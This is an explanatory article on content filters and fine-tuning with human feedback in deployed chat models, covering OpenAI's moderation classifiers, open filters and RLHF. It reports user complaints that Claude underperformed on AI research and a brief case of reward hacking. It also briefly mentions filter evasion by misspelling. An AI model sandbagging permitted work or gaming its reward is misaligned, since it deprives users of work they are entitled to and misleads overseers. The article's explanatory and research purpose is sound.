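# Content filters and fine-tuning with human feedback in deployed chat models

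## What are the two tools, and where does each act?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The companies that run these models use two main tools to shape what users read.

A content filter is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that runs separately from the chat model. It scores a request or a response against a list of undesired kinds of content, such as threats or sexual material, and a high enough score triggers some action. Fine-tuning with human feedback is further training of the chat model itself. People called raters write sample answers and compare the model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

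### A model that only predicts text

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They run a huge collection of text through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to the word or piece of a word (a "token") that came next. Engineers call the result a base model. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

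A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further with RLHF and other methods, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

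Sometimes a base model does not answer a request at all. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback. For comparison, OpenAI had asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with similar requests, such as to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This output is useless to a customer, but it is quite a reasonable prediction, since on a web page such a line could easily belong to a list of exercises.

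Customers could get better results from GPT-3 by wording their prompts carefully, but it would still produce falsehoods and abuse because it was trained to predict internet text, which contains both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the original training goal, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

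Training a model to follow instructions creates a problem when the instructions are bad. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. In its announcement, OpenAI called reliable refusal of unsafe instructions an open research problem and listed content filters among the other safeguards it would keep in place around the model.

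### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chat product for a scene in which a burglar tells a homeowner, "I will kill you." In a typical arrangement, the request first goes to an input filter, which scores it for each category of undesired content. The product's software compares each score with a threshold, above which the filter acts. If no score exceeds its threshold, the request goes to the chat model, which writes a response. That response may be a refusal, in which the model itself declines the request. An output filter then scores the response, and the user sees it if no score exceeds its threshold.

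There are two checks because a harmless request can draw a bad response, or the reverse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's filter of that year, also mentions providers who want assurance that a model will not break their policies, and business customers with sensitive uses, such as schools, who want tighter control than the general public needs.

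OpenAI's *Moderation*, the company's current guide for developers who build on its models, describes a filter that is separate from the model. A developer can ask for scores between 0 and 1 in thirteen categories for both the request and the response, while "the model still generates normally." The scores arrive with the finished text, and the developer's own software can then hide the response, send it to a human reviewer, take action against the account, or do nothing. The guide advises against treating a score as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that a refusal can set off the filter, since a message declining to help with a weapon still discusses a weapon. If a product shows the response word by word as the model writes it, the scores come only after the last word, when the user may already have read the whole response.

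Not every product has this arrangement. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models, which companies run on their own computers and sell access to, come with some built-in safety mechanism, such as filters on input and output. A developer who downloads an open model has to find and add filters. Two products can therefore use the same model but differ a good deal in what their users see, which is why François and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model.

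### Changing the model and checking its text

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between safeguards that developers build into a model's parameters and external safeguards that monitor and control the model in use. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives response *y* to request *x*. Fine-tuning changes *p* by shifting the parameters so that good tokens become more likely, as Lambert describes it. A filter leaves *p* unchanged and computes a score *s*(*y*) for a response that already exists, and the product withholds the response if *s*(*y*) is above the threshold.

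Suppose a model answers a certain kind of request with an unacceptable threat 20 times in 1,000. A filter that catches nine in ten of these threats lets 2 in 1,000 reach users. The model still writes all 20, and they will all reach users if someone switches the filter off or runs the model elsewhere without it. Fine-tuning that reduces the number the model writes from 20 to 2 gives users the same result, and the improvement carries over to every product that uses the model.

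Fine-tuning a model to improve one kind of answer can make others worse, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. OpenAI's first round of fine-tuning made GPT-3 worse at some reading and translation tests. A filter cannot have this side effect on a model, and it is much easier to adjust, since a company can move a threshold without training anything.

A user who gets a poor answer often cannot tell which of the two tools is responsible. In November 2026, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pearl (2026) quotes company spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus, who replied that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but that with the model Fable 5.2 it "limited some AI research skills in training". Such limits need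 not come from human feedback, but they are part of the model, so turning off a filter would not remove them.

### Thresholds and errors

The sentence "I will kill you" counts as violence under the rules Markov and colleagues wrote for OpenAI's filter, though they note that it might be perfectly acceptable in fiction. A filter given only those four words can't tell which case applies. With more of the conversation it can do better, but it will still make mistakes, either flagging acceptable text (a false positive) or letting undesired text through (a false negative).

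Two ratios describe how often this happens. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are undesired, and recall is the share of undesired texts that the filter flags. In an invented batch of 1,000 messages, 10 are real threats and 990 are acceptable. The same filter, with the same scores, might perform as follows at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Threats flagged (of 10) | Acceptable messages flagged (of 990) | Precision | Recall |
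|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 9 | 11 | 45% | 90% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the filter produces four false positives and two false negatives. Lowering the threshold catches one more threat but also blocks seven more harmless messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with a blocked harmless message. The counts don't measure this, so a company that picks a threshold is making its own judgment about both harms.

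Researchers compare filters without fixing a threshold by plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve (AUPRC). A perfect filter scores 1. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the company's current filter scores 0.950 on text for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, and 0.637 for harassment that includes a threat, the lowest of the thirteen categories. Some of that spread may come from the test data rather than the filter, because AUPRC tends to fall when undesired examples are scarce.

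Scarcity matters even more in daily use. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent involved hateful threats. At the second rate, a million prompts contain 170 hateful threats. A filter that caught all 170 but wrongly flagged one acceptable prompt in a thousand would also stop about 1,000 acceptable prompts, for a precision of roughly 15 percent. So when the targeted content is rare, most of the prompts a filter stops can be acceptable, even if it seldom flags acceptable text.

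All these figures depend on a prior decision about which texts are undesired. Raters make that decision by applying the company's definitions, and other people may disagree with it. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the filter gives a single frame from a war film a score of about 0.86 for violence. The flag is correct by the guide's definition, which covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, but a film student would call it a false positive. The novelist with the burglar is in the same position, so a filter can have excellent measured precision and still regularly interfere with that novelist's work.

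An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors fall mostly on one user group. A user group is a set of people who share a trait that may affect how the tools treat them, such as their language, dialect, age, state of health, profession, country or values. In the invented batch, at the threshold of 0.80, the filter flagged 4 of 990 acceptable messages, or 0.4 percent. If crime writers sent 20 of those 990 messages, including all four false positives, the filter stopped a fifth of their acceptable messages and none of anyone else's, though the overall rate was still 0.4 percent.

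### What "alignment" means for a chat product

People who build these tools often describe their aim as alignment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the word has several definitions, not all of them compatible. Because scientists know so little about what goals or values, if any, present systems have, most current research uses a working definition based on behaviour, under which a system is aligned if it behaves as intended.

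That leaves open what the system should match. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats a list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ in ordinary conversations. Someone who asks for the fastest way to lose weight has given a clear instruction, but following it literally could damage their health.

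It also leaves open whose intentions count. In the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, they could be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For a chat product, a workable meaning is behaviour that fits the wishes of users, the company and other people affected by the model's answers. These groups often want different things. A man who asks for help wording a threat to a former partner wants a frightening message, while the former partner wants no message at all and the company does not want to be involved. Ouyang and colleagues mention a less obvious conflict, in which a business builds a product on the model and wants people to spend as much time on it as possible, which those people may not want for themselves.

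People within each of the three parties also disagree with one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user whose family disagrees about euthanasia for a terminally ill uncle in a coma, and who asks the model how to weigh in. People disagree deeply about what a good response would be, and better training data will not make them agree. Ouyang and colleagues state that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

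OpenAI's researchers saw this difficulty in both tools early on. Markov and colleagues wrote that what counts as undesired varies with the use, the users and the region, but they still had to draw up one list of categories. OpenAI wrote in its InstructGPT announcement that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group whose preferences should count for more. Yet the usual method combines many people's ratings into a single signal and trains one model on it. How well can two tools built from general categories and pooled ratings serve people who differ in language, age, health, profession, country and values?

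## How is a filter built from categories of undesired content?

A filter can find only what someone has defined, so its developers start with a category scheme, which lists and defines each kind of undesired content. Markov and colleagues documented the whole process of building the filter that OpenAI offered to outside developers in 2022, from wording the categories to the last checks before release. OpenAI describes the training of its current filter in much the same terms.

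### Five categories and eight scores

The 2022 scheme has five main categories. Three of them have grades of severity, and the filter should leave content in the mildest grade alone.

| Category | Undesired, most severe first | Expressly acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors; activities that could be illegal in real life; other erotic content | Sex education, medical material and other non-erotic content |
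| Hateful content | Threats or calls for violence against a group; derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements | Neutral mentions of a group; hate speech quoted in order to comment on it |
| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats and support for violence | Neutral depictions of violence in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions of self-harm, or support for it | No separate grade |
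| Harassment | Content that may torment or annoy people in real life, or make harassment more likely | No separate grade |

The filter produces eight scores, one for each main category and one each for the most severe grade of sexual, hateful and violent content. Separate scores let a product treat a call to kill all members of a group differently from a claim that they are dishonest, because the two can have different consequences. The grades also reduced disagreement among the people who labelled the training texts.

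Under the right-hand column, the filter should allow a pupil's question about contraception and a journalist's quotation from a racist speech, if the purpose is clear from the text.

Some of the filter's definitions follow one country's rules. Markov and colleagues note that the grade for illegal sexual activities mostly matched what is illegal in the United States, so a developer in Kenya or Brazil who used the filter also adopted that US-based definition. In the longer version of their paper, they add that much of their data came from a US-centred context and that they designed the scheme to fit it. Only about 5 percent of the training samples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not yet rigorously tested the filter on other languages.

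### Labels that raters can agree on

Raters apply the scheme to individual texts, and their labels become the training data. If the instructions are vague, raters rely on personal judgement and label similar texts differently, so the filter learns from contradictory examples. Markov and colleagues therefore wrote detailed definitions with as little overlap as possible. They also held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous texts and cases where the outside raters disagreed with OpenAI's auditors. They then added examples and sharper definitions to the instructions.

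The auditors then checked whether raters were following the instructions. Simple agreement rates are misleading here because undesired content is rare. If 4 of 10,000 prompts involve self-harm, a careless rater who marks every prompt as acceptable will still agree with the auditor 99.96 percent of the time. OpenAI's auditors instead drew 20 texts for each category, ten that raters had labelled as undesired and ten that the current filter scored above 0.5. The first ten can expose acceptable texts that raters wrongly marked as undesired, and the other ten can expose undesired texts that raters missed. The auditors summarized the results with an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high.

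Wrong labels still got through, so the researchers also used the filter to look for them. They split the training data into two halves, trained a separate model on each, and scored each half with the model trained on the other. They treated a text as suspect if its label conflicted with the model's prediction. Auditors checked a random sample of the suspect texts, and if more than 30 percent of the sample had wrong labels, raters relabelled all the suspect texts.

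This procedure makes labels consistent by removing raters' personal judgement, which also removes any record of their disagreement. If ten raters used their own judgement on an article that quotes a slur in order to criticise it, six might find it acceptable and four might not. Under the instructions, quotation for the sake of commentary is acceptable, so all ten give it the same label, and the filter cannot learn from the training data that four of them would have objected. A high rate of agreement therefore shows that raters understood the rule, but not how many of them, or of the product's users, think it is right.

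Disagreement had some influence, since difficult cases from the calibration sessions led to changes in the instructions. But OpenAI's researchers decided how to resolve those cases, and the disagreement wasn't recorded in the labels. Markov and colleagues wrote that disagreement may be "a meaningful signal" in texts from or about marginalised people, and they cited work that keeps each rater's label instead of a majority vote, which a later section covers. I expect a company that needs one filter with predictable behaviour to choose consistent labels most of the time, though that choice favours whoever writes the instructions.

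### Finding rare examples

A filter needs many examples of each kind of undesired content, and ordinary traffic contains very few. OpenAI found a rate of 0.017 percent for hateful threats, so raters would have to read nearly six million randomly chosen prompts to collect a thousand examples.

OpenAI's answer was active learning, in which the current version of the filter helps to choose the texts that people label next. The system takes a large random sample of production data (the texts that customers' products actually send), masks personal information and scores every text. It then picks texts for labelling in three ways:

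- at random, so that part of the training data still resembles normal traffic;
- from texts that score above a threshold in some category, since these are likely to be undesired;
- from texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the filter is least certain and a label should teach it most.

The researchers combine the three sets and weight each group of texts by the square root of its size so that no one source dominates. A group of 10,000 texts then outweighs a group of 100 by ten to one instead of a hundred to one.

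To test active learning, Markov and colleagues trained a filter on 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds of selection. In each round, the filter scored 500,000 production texts, and the researchers chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the filter. For comparison, they repeated the process with purely random selection. About 40 percent of the texts chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, against 3.4 percent of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67 percent of the actively chosen texts and 0.03 percent of the random ones, or about 13 in a batch of 2,000 compared with fewer than one. After three rounds, the filter trained with active learning performed better in every category than the one trained with random selection.

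Using a filter's own scores to select its training examples can leave gaps. If the filter gives some kind of threat a score near zero, perhaps because the threat is in a language or slang that was scarce in the training data, it will not be among the texts selected for high or uncertain scores. Only the random part of the selection can find it, and random selection is very bad at finding rare content. The auditors' second set of ten texts has the same gap because it also depends on the filter's scores.

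Active learning can't start without a filter, and public datasets had little on self-harm or graphic violence. The researchers therefore asked GPT-3 to write examples from a template. In one version, they requested a forum post, told by a friend, about a teenage girl who had cut herself the week before. The post had to include the word "camera", contain some errors and avoid the phrase "self-harm". Changing these details at random produced varied texts, which people then labelled. Later, for categories that still had too few examples, the researchers showed GPT-3 real undesired texts and asked for more, which people also labelled.

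Markov and colleagues also tried adding generated texts without having people label them. They generated twice as many texts as their labelled dataset contained and assumed that each one matched its prompt. Adding these texts to the training data reduced the filter's performance. Earlier studies had found such data useful, but they had started with few or no labelled examples. OpenAI already had a large set of good labels, and the researchers suspect that errors in the new labels made the filter worse.

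### Public text and real traffic

Public research datasets already contained thousands of labelled texts, but filters trained on them did badly on OpenAI's traffic. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, while customers' texts were much longer and often contained prompts with several worked examples. A filter trained on tweets can learn patterns that don't help it classify other kinds of text.

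The researchers tried to prevent this with domain-adversarial training, which pushes a model to ignore the differences between two sources of text. The model has three parts. A feature extractor *f*<sub>z</sub> turns a text into a list of numbers, a classification head *f*<sub>c</sub> uses those numbers to predict the categories, and a critic *f*<sub>d</sub> uses the same numbers to tell the two sources apart. For public texts *D*<sub>s</sub> and production texts *D*<sub>t</sub>, the critic's success is the gap between its average outputs:

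*L*<sub>d</sub> = | average of *f*<sub>d</sub>(*f*<sub>z</sub>(*x*)) over *D*<sub>s</sub> − average of *f*<sub>d</sub>(*f*<sub>z</sub>(*x*)) over *D*<sub>t</sub> |

With *L*<sub>c</sub> for the ordinary classification error and θ for the parameters of each part, the whole objective is

min over θ<sub>z</sub>, θ<sub>c</sub> of { *L*<sub>c</sub> + λ · max over θ<sub>d</sub> of *L*<sub>d</sub> }

The inner "max" trains the critic to make the gap as wide as possible. The outer "min" trains the extractor and classifier to classify well, and also trains the extractor to narrow the gap. If even a well-trained critic finds no gap, the numbers contain little information about where a text came from, and the classifier cannot rely on quirks of Twitter. The critic could widen the gap just by scaling up its outputs, so the researchers kept its parameters between −0.01 and 0.01. They set λ, the weight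 on narrowing the gap, to 0.01.

The production texts need no labels, because training the critic requires only the source of each text. Adding 100,000 unlabelled production texts in this way to about 90,000 labelled public texts raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281 and for hateful threats from 0.393 to 0.643.

Labelled production texts helped far more. Markov and colleagues trained filters without the critic on three datasets and tested them all on production traffic. The first dataset contained only the public texts. The second added 69,000 synthetic sentences, written mainly to stop false flags on the names of social groups. The third also added 60,000 labelled production texts.

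| Category | Public texts | With synthetic sentences | With production texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Once the filter had the production labels, domain-adversarial training added little. The filter's score rose from 0.621 to 0.632 on self-harm and fell from 0.843 to 0.818 on hateful content. The method is therefore most useful early in a project, before a company has labelled much of its own traffic.

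These are large gains, but the test texts came from the same traffic as the new training texts. The filter got better at handling texts from the mix of customers OpenAI had in 2022, most of whom wrote in English. It could perform quite differently in a hospital or a Hindi-language school. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test, since the company kept the production data private for its customers' sake. It asked customers for consent before training on their texts and let them opt out.

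### The classifier and its last checks

The classifier began as a small GPT model that OpenAI had already trained on a large body of text. The researchers replaced the final layer, which predicts the next token, with eight small networks called heads. Each head turns the model's internal representation of the text into one score. Because the heads are independent, a call to attack a religious group can score high for both hate and violence. The researchers had also tried a single larger network with eight outputs, but it needed more parameters and caused more interference between the categories.

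Before release, the developers checked whether the filter was reacting to the right words. They deleted tokens from each training text one at a time until its score dropped below 0.8, then examined the text that remained just before that point. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. Judging by other companies' filters and keyword lists, about 97 percent of these remnants were unsafe.

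The other 3 percent revealed several faults. Full stops contributed to the score. Some remnants were long and close to the original text, which suggested that the filter had memorised its training data. It also performed poorly on misspellings and on words with spaces between the letters, both of which people use to get past filters.

Markov and colleagues found the 97 percent reassuring, with some justification. But the test also shows that a score can stay high when only sixteen characters are left and the other seven hundred are removed. That is worrying for the exemptions in the category scheme, because a quotation can only be distinguished from an endorsement by the surrounding text.

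Staff then tried to provoke mistakes by hand, a practice called red-teaming. They found that the "#" sign raised the score for hate, probably because many hateful training examples were short tweets. The researchers responded by adding synthetic texts and changing the mix of sources. When OpenAI first offered the filter to developers, it held back the harassment category for more work.

### Each filter wins on its own labels

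Markov and colleagues compared their filter with Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score how "toxic" a comment is. Newspapers and researchers used it widely. On OpenAI's own test set of public texts, OpenAI's filter had a higher AUPRC than Perspective, with 0.797 to 0.691 for hateful content and 0.737 to 0.520 for violence. On test data from Jigsaw, Perspective scored higher, with 0.977 to 0.930 for toxic comments and 0.749 to 0.614 for threats.

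OpenAI and Jigsaw defined their categories differently. Perspective's threat score covers an intention to hurt a person or group, whereas OpenAI's violence category also includes gory description. If a text describes a mutilated body but threatens nobody, OpenAI's test set labels it as violence, so a low threat score from Perspective counts as an error even though it is correct under Jigsaw's definition. OpenAI had no category for comments that are merely rude, so the researchers used its harassment score as a substitute for toxicity and marked such comparisons as approximate. Perspective outperformed OpenAI's filter on most of Jigsaw's labels, even though OpenAI's filter had been trained on half of Jigsaw's training data.

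Third-party data are a better guide, although they have their own definitions. OpenAI's filter scored higher on hateful tweets (0.647 to 0.596) and on 478 posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront (0.905 to 0.875). It scored lower on "offensive" tweets (0.702 to 0.792), another category it did not have. OpenAI's filter seems to have been somewhat better at detecting hate speech, but the comparison does not show that it was better overall.

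Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, apply the same reasoning to the hundreds of studies that used Jigsaw's tool. They argue that a good score on a benchmark shows that a filter follows the benchmark's labels, which may not match the concept in the benchmark's title. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its raters could apply the label if a comment met either part of this definition. A filter could therefore match the labels perfectly and still not measure toxicity as Jigsaw defined it.

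Definitions can also shift without notice. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without publishing a record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version of Perspective to rescore a well-known collection of prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49 percent. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to check the old scores. According to OpenAI's *omni-moderation-latest*, developers can choose a dated version of OpenAI's filter to keep its behaviour the same.

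### How OpenAI's filter has changed

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the filter that the company still documented for developers in June 2026. The filter uses GPT-4o, which can process images, and has thirteen categories. Two of the new ones cover advice on breaking the law, with "how to shoplift" as the standard example. They concern what a reader could do with a text, whereas the 2022 categories mostly concerned what it expresses or depicts. This difference matters more once people ask chat models for instructions.

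Self-harm now has three scores, one each for content that promotes or depicts it, content that gives instructions for it, and messages in which the writer expresses an intention to do it. The third score is useful because the writer may need help, and a product can respond with a crisis line number instead of hiding the message.

Other definitions have also changed. Content now counts as hate only if it targets people for their race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. Abuse of any other group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Age is not on the list, so by this wording contempt for old people is harassment. The published definition of violence no longer includes the 2022 exemption for neutral depictions in context. The definition of sexual content still exempts sex education.

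OpenAI reports AUPRC figures on its public test data that are only roughly comparable with those from 2022 because the scheme has changed. AUPRC rose from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment and from 0.737 to 0.875 for violence, but fell slightly for hateful content, from 0.797 to 0.790.

The improvement outside English was larger. In OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages, the new filter did 42 percent better than the previous one and improved in 98 percent of the languages. Telugu improved by a factor of 6.4 and Bengali by 5.6. These multiples depend as much on how poor the old filter was as on how good the new one is, but OpenAI also reports that Spanish, Polish, Vietnamese and several other languages now score higher than English did before.

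The filter can check images for violence, self-harm and adult sexual content, which together make up six of its thirteen categories. According to OpenAI's developer guide, an image sent without text scores 0 in the other seven. A racist cartoon sent without text therefore scores 0 for hate, which a developer could easily mistake for a clean result. The filter does not handle audio. Only approved organisations may use OpenAI's separate classifier for sexual images of children.

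The company also calibrated the scores to better match the probability that a text breaks the relevant policy. If the calibration is good, about seven in ten texts that score 0.7 will be violations.

### Open filters and their categories

Developers can also download filters and run them on their own computers. Many of these are language models that output their classification as text. The best known is probably Meta's Llama Guard, which outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes. The documentation page *Llama Guard* lists 14 categories from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, from violent crimes to abuse of tools that execute code. Version 3's text models cover eight languages, and a separate Vision model also takes images. Version 4 handles text and images in a single model, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes it as a filter for both requests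 and responses.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Much of that coverage comes from the underlying language model and from translation. Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data, and Alibaba translated examples into 15 more languages with its own translation model. Other Qwen models chose most of the safety labels by voting, and a small set of human labels served as a check. In a test of harmful prompts, the largest version had an F1 score of 92.1 out of 100 in English and averaged 83.9 across 30 less widely used languages.

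*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's newest filter, a smaller model that judges a request, an image and a response together in 12 languages. On requests that combine text and images, it reached an F1 score of 0.81, against 0.68 for the best alternative tested, but on text alone it scored slightly below Qwen3Guard. It still wrongly flags scanned forms and similar documents, which can look like private information, and it can't process audio, video or more than one image at a time.

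| Filter | Categories | Languages | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | 5, with 8 scores | Mostly English | Text |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 13 | Tested in 40 | Text; images in 6 categories |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | 8 | Text; images in a separate model |
| Qwen3Guard, 2025 | 9 | 119 | Text |
| Nemotron 3.5, 2026 | 13 core, plus finer ones | 12 | Text and one image |

Filters differ in what their categories cover as well as in how many they have. Qwen3Guard has one category for copyright violations and another for politically sensitive topics, which it defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. *ProGuard* (2025), a filter for text and images, has categories for false information and for psychological horror, which includes depictions of emotional despair or isolation. It might therefore flag a painting of a lonely figure, which OpenAI's scheme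 would allow. *Opir* (2026) is the most detailed, with 996 labels. Singh and colleagues point out that the field has no common standard for categories of harm, which makes it hard to combine datasets from different sources.

Filters do best on their own developers' labels. Alibaba tested several on its Chinese dataset of politically sensitive prompts. Alibaba's own largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6, Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8, and a filter from Google scored 13.0. The other developers had not built their filters to detect this category.

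Alibaba's researchers tried to allow for such differences with a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. They trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was strict and the other lenient, and labelled a text controversial when the two disagreed. A developer can run the filter in strict mode, which treats these texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The third label recovers some of the information that precise labelling instructions remove, but disagreements between models may not match those among people.

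The choice of mode changes only how the model treats borderline texts, but it makes a large difference to the scores. On the test set that OpenAI released in 2022, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. On Aegis, a stricter dataset from NVIDIA, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode.

Alibaba reports an average of 90.0 on seven English tests and states that this uses the better mode's score on each test. Developers of a real product have to pick one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier filter trained on 17 languages. No single setting suits all seven datasets because their makers disagreed about what is unsafe.

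Most filters still use a fixed list of categories, according to *Shieldstral* (2026). The filter in that paper instead answers a question that the developer writes in ordinary language. *GLiGuard* (2026) combines elements of both approaches, with 14 categories of harm whose definitions are part of the input.

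## How does fine-tuning on human preferences change a model's answers?

The other main tool is fine-tuning with human feedback. Its best-documented early commercial example is InstructGPT, which became the default model in OpenAI's developer service in January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three steps. First, raters wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. Then they ranked the model's answers, and a second model learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the first model answered new prompts, the second model scored the answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

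The method came from research on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the usual reward, such as points in a game, with one learned from people who chose the better of two short stretches of behaviour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did the same with summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues applied that procedure to almost anything customers asked for, mostly writing, along with questions, brainstorming and chat.

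### Sample answers

The first step used about 13,000 prompts. Raters wrote about 11,300 of them, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely sent it plain instructions. The prompts were less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers reused instructions with different examples.

One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. A human rater wrote a sentence about a lucky introduction to someone called Tom. Given the same prompt, GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each with a request to use the word in a sentence. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the rater's answer in the same way that it was originally trained to predict internet text.

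Sample answers take skill and time to write, and each shows the model one good answer without showing how much worse the alternatives are. People can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one, so the next step uses their comparisons.

### A score that predicts rankings

For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so a rater who ranks nine responses supplies up to 36 comparisons. The researchers dropped ties.

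These comparisons trained the reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a new final layer that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for request *x* and response *y*. The difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first response:

P(*y*<sub>1</sub> preferred to *y*<sub>2</sub>) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

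Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs, where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the response that the rater preferred and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the other one:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>))

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69 percent chance that a rater prefers the first. If the rater did prefer the first, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training pushes the scores further apart. If the rater preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the scores closer together, about twice as hard.

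The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the sample answers written by the raters averaged zero.

A rater may prefer a response because it is accurate, polite or short, or because it declines to help with something dangerous. The ranking doesn't record the reason, and the reward model combines all these qualities into one number. On new comparisons by the raters whose rankings had trained it, the model picked the preferred response only about 72 percent of the time, close to the rate at which raters agreed with one another.

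### Reinforcement learning against the score

The third step used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human labels. For each prompt, the chat model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO compares the score with what another model had predicted. PPO then makes the response's tokens more likely if the score was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. It also keeps each update small, because once a token's probability has moved by about a fifth in the favoured direction, moving it further in that round brings no gain.

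The run covered 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored them all without human review. Automatic scoring lets a modest number of human rankings influence this much text, but it also gives the chat model many chances to find responses that score well for bad reasons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model and produces nonsense with a high score.

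In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their human preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chat model against one reward model and used the other as an independent check. The two reward models' scores agreed well for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher average scores than the independent one, so part of the apparent improvement was not real. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem.

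The usual protection is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model in training gives response *y*, and *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) the probability under the model that came out of the first step. Training then maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) ]

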